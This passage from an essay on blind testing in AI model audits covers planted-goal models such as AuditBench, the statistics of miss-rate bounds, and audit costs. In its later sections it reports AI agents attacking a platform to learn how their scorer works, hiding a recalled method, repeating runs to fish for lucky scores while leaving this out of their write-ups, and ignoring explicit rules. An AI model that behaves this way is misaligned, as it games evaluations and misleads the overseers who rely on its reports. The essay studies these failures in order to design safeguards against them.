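The two-hour figure, from Treutlein and colleagues' sabotage game, is the only one measured in an audit of AI models. Nobody has measured lost discoveries in any of these fields, although they are the drawback researchers complain about most.

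The cost of test material can fall quickly. Hundl and colleagues report that Houston's drugs section spent $5,300 on blind samples in 2017 and $165 in 2018, after the police began supplying drugs they were about to destroy. A key holder could similarly save money by reusing training documents across planted models. But batches are easy to recognise. Houston's toxicologists spotted some tests because several kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together.

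### How many tests an error rate needs

Suppose an auditor misses a planted goal with probability *p*, and each test is independent of the others. The chance of finding the goal in all of *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a high miss rate would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time, it is reasonable to rule that rate out. The highest rate that survives, called the 95 per cent upper bound, therefore satisfies

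(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For five tests, the fifth root of 0.05 is 0.549, so the bound is 45 per cent.

| Tests without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 tests, 3/*n* is a good approximation. A single miss raises the number of tests needed for a 5 per cent bound from 59 to 93.

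By this standard, the best-known successes establish very little about error rates. Bowman caught all three saboteurs and cleared both decoys, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63 per cent and a false-alarm rate of up to 78 per cent. Houston's firearms examiners made no false matches in 143 comparisons of items from different guns, which puts the upper bound on their false-match rate at 2.1 per cent if each comparison counts as an independent test. But the comparisons came from at most 51 cases, and 51 independent tests would give a bound of 5.7 per cent.

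A few tests are much better at exposing a bad method than at certifying a good one. An auditor who misses half of all planted goals has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five tests without a miss. Five tests are therefore well worth running, as long as nobody quotes the result as an error rate.

The formula assumes independent tests, and planted models are rarely independent. Sheshadri and colleagues made the 56 models in *AuditBench* from 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways. An auditor who thinks of checking for flattery will probably catch all four flattering models, while one who doesn't may miss all four. For an auditor who found the planted behaviour in every model, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 5.2 per cent if all 56 tests were independent. If the four versions of each behaviour were always caught or missed together, there would be only 14 independent tests,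 and the bound would be 19 per cent. For cases in between, the usual approximation divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With *m* = 4 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 56 models count as about 22 independent tests, and the bound is roughly 12.5 per cent.

All 56 models also share a base, Llama 3.3 70B. If a tool happens to suit that model's activations, it will do well on all 56, and testing it on more Llama-based models would not show how well it works on others. Sheshadri and colleagues have released versions based on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, which helps, but that still covers only two base models. A shared base can also make the scores misleading, because the researchers did not remove Llama's own oddities. An agent may report a real fault that every model in the set has and get no credit for it.

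*AuditBench*'s 16 runs per model measure how consistent the agent is on that model. They don't measure how it would do on a new one, so repeated runs don't count as extra tests either.

### The price of one audit

The estimates below are for a language model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the main *AuditBench* models. They rest on these assumptions:

- An ordinary audit, with no blinding, takes one analyst 80 hours and uses 200 chip-hours of computing.
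- An hour of anybody's time costs the company $150.
- An hour on an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs $3.
- Text written by an AI model costs $10 per million tokens.

Of these, only the chip price has good evidence behind it. The H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows $2.82, while EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised rate of $3.53. Prices may change soon, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips.

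*AuditBench* gives a recipe for a planted model. The more expensive version trains Llama once on each of 40,000 documents that describe the behaviour, changing only a small set of added parameters. At 1,000 tokens per document, that makes 40 million tokens. Training takes at most about six operations per parameter per token, so the total for Llama's 70 billion parameters is at most about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^6), or 1.7 × 10^19 operations. A chip that does 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second needs about 16 hours, which costs less than $50. Doubling this to cover training the model not to confess, and allowing three attempts to get a model that works, brings the total to about 100 hours, or $300. Writing the documents costs $400 at the assumed price. A planted model costs about $700 in computing and text, plus an estimated 20 hours for somebody to design the behaviour and check that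 the model shows it.

In the low-effort version of the audit, the analyst first records predictions and a scoring rule in a dated registry. A colleague gives the model's files coded names and removes any mention of the suspected goal from the documents. The analyst then describes the model's goal and predicts what it will do in new situations. An AI agent that can only chat with the model makes its own predictions, and a grader scores both sets without knowing who made which.

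The full version adds a key holder, two planted models and two decoys. The key holder submits the planted models and decoys as ordinary work over several months, so that they do not arrive as an obvious batch. The analyst audits each as thoroughly as the real model.

| Item | Hours | Staff | Computing and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit | 80 | $12,000 | $600 |
| Writing and registering predictions | 8 | $1,200 | $0 |
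| Coding files and removing clues | 4 | $600 | $0 |
| New test situations and blind grading | 8 | $1,200 | $100 |
| Cheap version, total | 100 | $15,000 | $700 |
| Key holder | 40 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Making two planted models | 40 | $6,000 | $1,400 |
| Making two decoys | 20 | $3,000 | $1,400 |
| Auditing these four models | 400 | $60,000 | $2,800 |
| Full version, total | 600 | $90,000 | $6,300 |

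The cheap version costs $15,700, about a quarter more than an audit without blinding. The full version costs $96,300, about six times as much. Computing and text make up less than 7 per cent of the full version's cost, and doubling chip prices would raise the total by under 5 per cent. Most of the money pays skilled people to examine models that the company made only to test the examiners. For the maze network, which is 20,000 times smaller than Llama, computing would cost almost nothing, but the work would take about as many hours.

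To save money, it makes more sense for a company to spread out its test models than to give auditors less time for them. Auditors given less time would know which models were tests, and the company would learn little about how they perform in a real audit. Each test model costs about $20,000 to make and audit, so one test for every 20 real audits, which is Houston's rate, adds about $1,000 to the price of each real audit.

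At that rate, though, the company won't establish a low error rate in any practical amount of time. The 59 planted models needed for a 5 per cent bound would cost about $1.2 million, and the 59 decoys needed for the same bound on false alarms would cost nearly as much again. A team that received three planted models a year and no decoys would need almost 20 years to get through the first 59. Unannounced tests of human auditors are still worth having because they expose faults in the process, such as the ticked box that two people in Houston overlooked.

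### An AI agent as the analyst

Much of this changes if the analyst is an AI agent. *AuditBench*'s agent writes 25,000 tokens per run, which would cost 25 cents at the assumed price. Even if reading the tools' output costs ten times as much, a run costs less than $3. Testing the agent on 59 planted models would cost around $220,000, nearly all of it to make the models. The result would apply only to the agent, so a company that relies on human auditors would still not know how often they miss things.

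Because an agent can start afresh each time, the key holder could give it the same model twice, once with the training team's suspicion and once without, which can't be done with a person. The key holder could also make the suspicion false in some runs. Comparing the answers would show how much the suspicion sways the agent and how many discoveries it misses when it works blind. Running each condition 16 times on each of *AuditBench*'s 56 models would take 1,792 runs and cost about $5,000. This would be the first direct measurement of the benefits and drawbacks of blinding in an audit of this kind, and it seems a better use of the money than covering a quarter of the cost of one human test model.

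An agent that learned the answer in training is not blind, even if it has no memory of earlier runs. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper. Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation and built on a partial version of the method, but did not mention the method in its account of the work. *AuditBench*, a published set of models with planted behaviours, has the same weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues told every model in the set that it was "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", so an agent that had read about the benchmark could recognise a test from the name alone and choose from a list of 14 behaviours. The key holder should make new models with planted behaviours after the agent's training cutoff, keep them private,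 and ask the agent to guess the behaviour before it examines anything. If the agent guesses better than chance, the test is not blind.

The answer key must also be out of the agent's reach. METR and Redwood Research investigated a large group of AI agents that had attacked the Hugging Face platform. The agents' most common reason for joining in was to learn how their own test's scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). A human analyst can promise not to open a file, as LIGO's did, but for an agent, the key holder should keep the key on a separate system and start grading only after the agent's session has closed.

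An agent's report can also leave out how it selected its results. Owen and Bye gave each of two agents 3,000 chip-hours, worth about $9,000 at the price above. Both agents struggled, and began to repeat almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. One wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up. The other did not mention them in its write-up at all, and the researchers had to check every result themselves. Physicists' remedy of hiding the result suits this problem well, because an agent that cannot see its scores cannot tell which run was lucky. A program should also log every run, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's count.

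Written instructions are not enough to enforce these practices. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents worked on questions from existing studies and ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for a review and how long the paper could be. The software should therefore control when an auditing agent can see each piece of information. For example, it could block access to the description of the training set-up until the agent has submitted its first record.

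### Three objections

Blinding removes context that researchers need when they explore a network. The maze team got the idea of decision squares from context, and a hint about one suspicious program might have helped *AuditBench*'s agent recognise the cheating it missed. In a safety audit, missing a dangerous goal is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so there should be a good reason for any practice that makes auditors less likely to find such a goal.

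This objection applies to blinding exploration, but not to blinding the test that follows. A team investigating yesterday's incident should use everything it knows to form a theory, then test the theory on a closed test set or have a second analyst judge it. When there is no incident to start from, sequential unmasking loses little, because the analyst eventually gets all the context. It takes a few days, and there is a risk that an early wrong idea sticks.

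Skilled analysts are also scarce, and this seems to me the hardest objection to answer.

The full version takes 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, and 400 of those hours are spent on planted models that nobody will ever use. A team of three that spends a summer on planted models delays its work on real ones. Once a test is over, its analysts can't take it blind again, and neither can any colleagues who have heard the answer.

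The scarcity is a good argument for the version that takes only 20 hours more than an ordinary audit. It matters less for the supporting roles, because a key holder or a grader has to be careful and discreet but does not need to be able to read activations. In Houston, one person did most of the work of the blind programme.

Auditors may also dislike being tested. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* surveyed 338 fingerprint examiners and found no strong feelings about blind tests, but examiners whose laboratories used them viewed them more favourably. Examiners may get used to the tests, or laboratories with willing staff may be more likely to introduce them.

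The third objection is that prediction makes blinding unnecessary. If an analyst's description of a goal correctly predicts what the model does in situations the analyst has never seen, it hardly matters what the analyst knew or hoped. Neither affects what the model does, and a program can count the correct predictions without a grader. *Pando* scores its agents this way.

For claims about ordinary behaviour, this is largely correct, and a team that can take only one precaution should choose held-out prediction. But good predictions do not show where an analyst's knowledge came from. Somebody who knows the training set-up may be able to predict where the mouse will go without examining the network's internals, and the method for reading them would wrongly get the credit. Whoever chooses the new situations can also fail to test for a goal they had not thought of.

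Prediction works least well for goals that rarely affect behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in one situation in 1,000, and the test uses 100 situations drawn at random. There is a 90 per cent chance (0.999^100) that none of them triggers the misbehaviour, so an analyst who wrote "no hidden goal" would usually get a perfect score. A planted model with an equally rare trigger can show whether the auditors would have noticed such a goal, because the key holder knows that the trigger exists and can check whether they found it.

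### Conflicts, and an order of adoption

Some of these practices conflict. If every real audit had a public registry entry, auditors could identify the unannounced tests by their lack of one. The key holder can prevent this by registering both real and test audits in sealed entries that are dated but stay private until the audit is over. Sequential unmasking makes planted models harder to prepare, because an auditor who receives training records in stages will expect them for the test models too, and somebody has to forge them. A language model with random parameters produces gibberish, which auditors would recognize, so tests that use untrained copies have to be announced.

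Over time, openness conflicts with blinding. Other researchers can check a result only if they can get the planted models, but any model a company publishes may end up in the training data of the next AI auditor. A reasonable compromise is to keep each set private while it is in use, then publish it and make a new one. A planted model costs about $700 in computing and text, so the main burden of replacing it is the time spent thinking of a new behaviour.

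A team that uses none of these practices should start with dated predictions and held-out tests, which need nobody's permission and add about a day. Coded files and blind grading should come next, because they require only a colleague's help. The untrained-copy control is worth running whenever the team adopts a new tool, but there is little reason to repeat it for every audit.

Case managers should be in place before any unannounced test, and *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* treats them as a necessary condition for such tests. Sequential unmasking then adds little work, because the case manager already controls which documents the analyst receives.

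Announced tests with planted models and decoys can start at about the same time, with AI agents doing most of the repetitions and people doing a few. The team will learn from these tests whether its planted goals are realistic, which it needs to know before presenting them as real. Unannounced tests come last, and only at a company that runs enough audits to hide them among. Houston took almost three years to extend its tests from toxicology to audio and video work, and by then the Quality Division had learned from the earlier sections most of the ways analysts can recognize a test.
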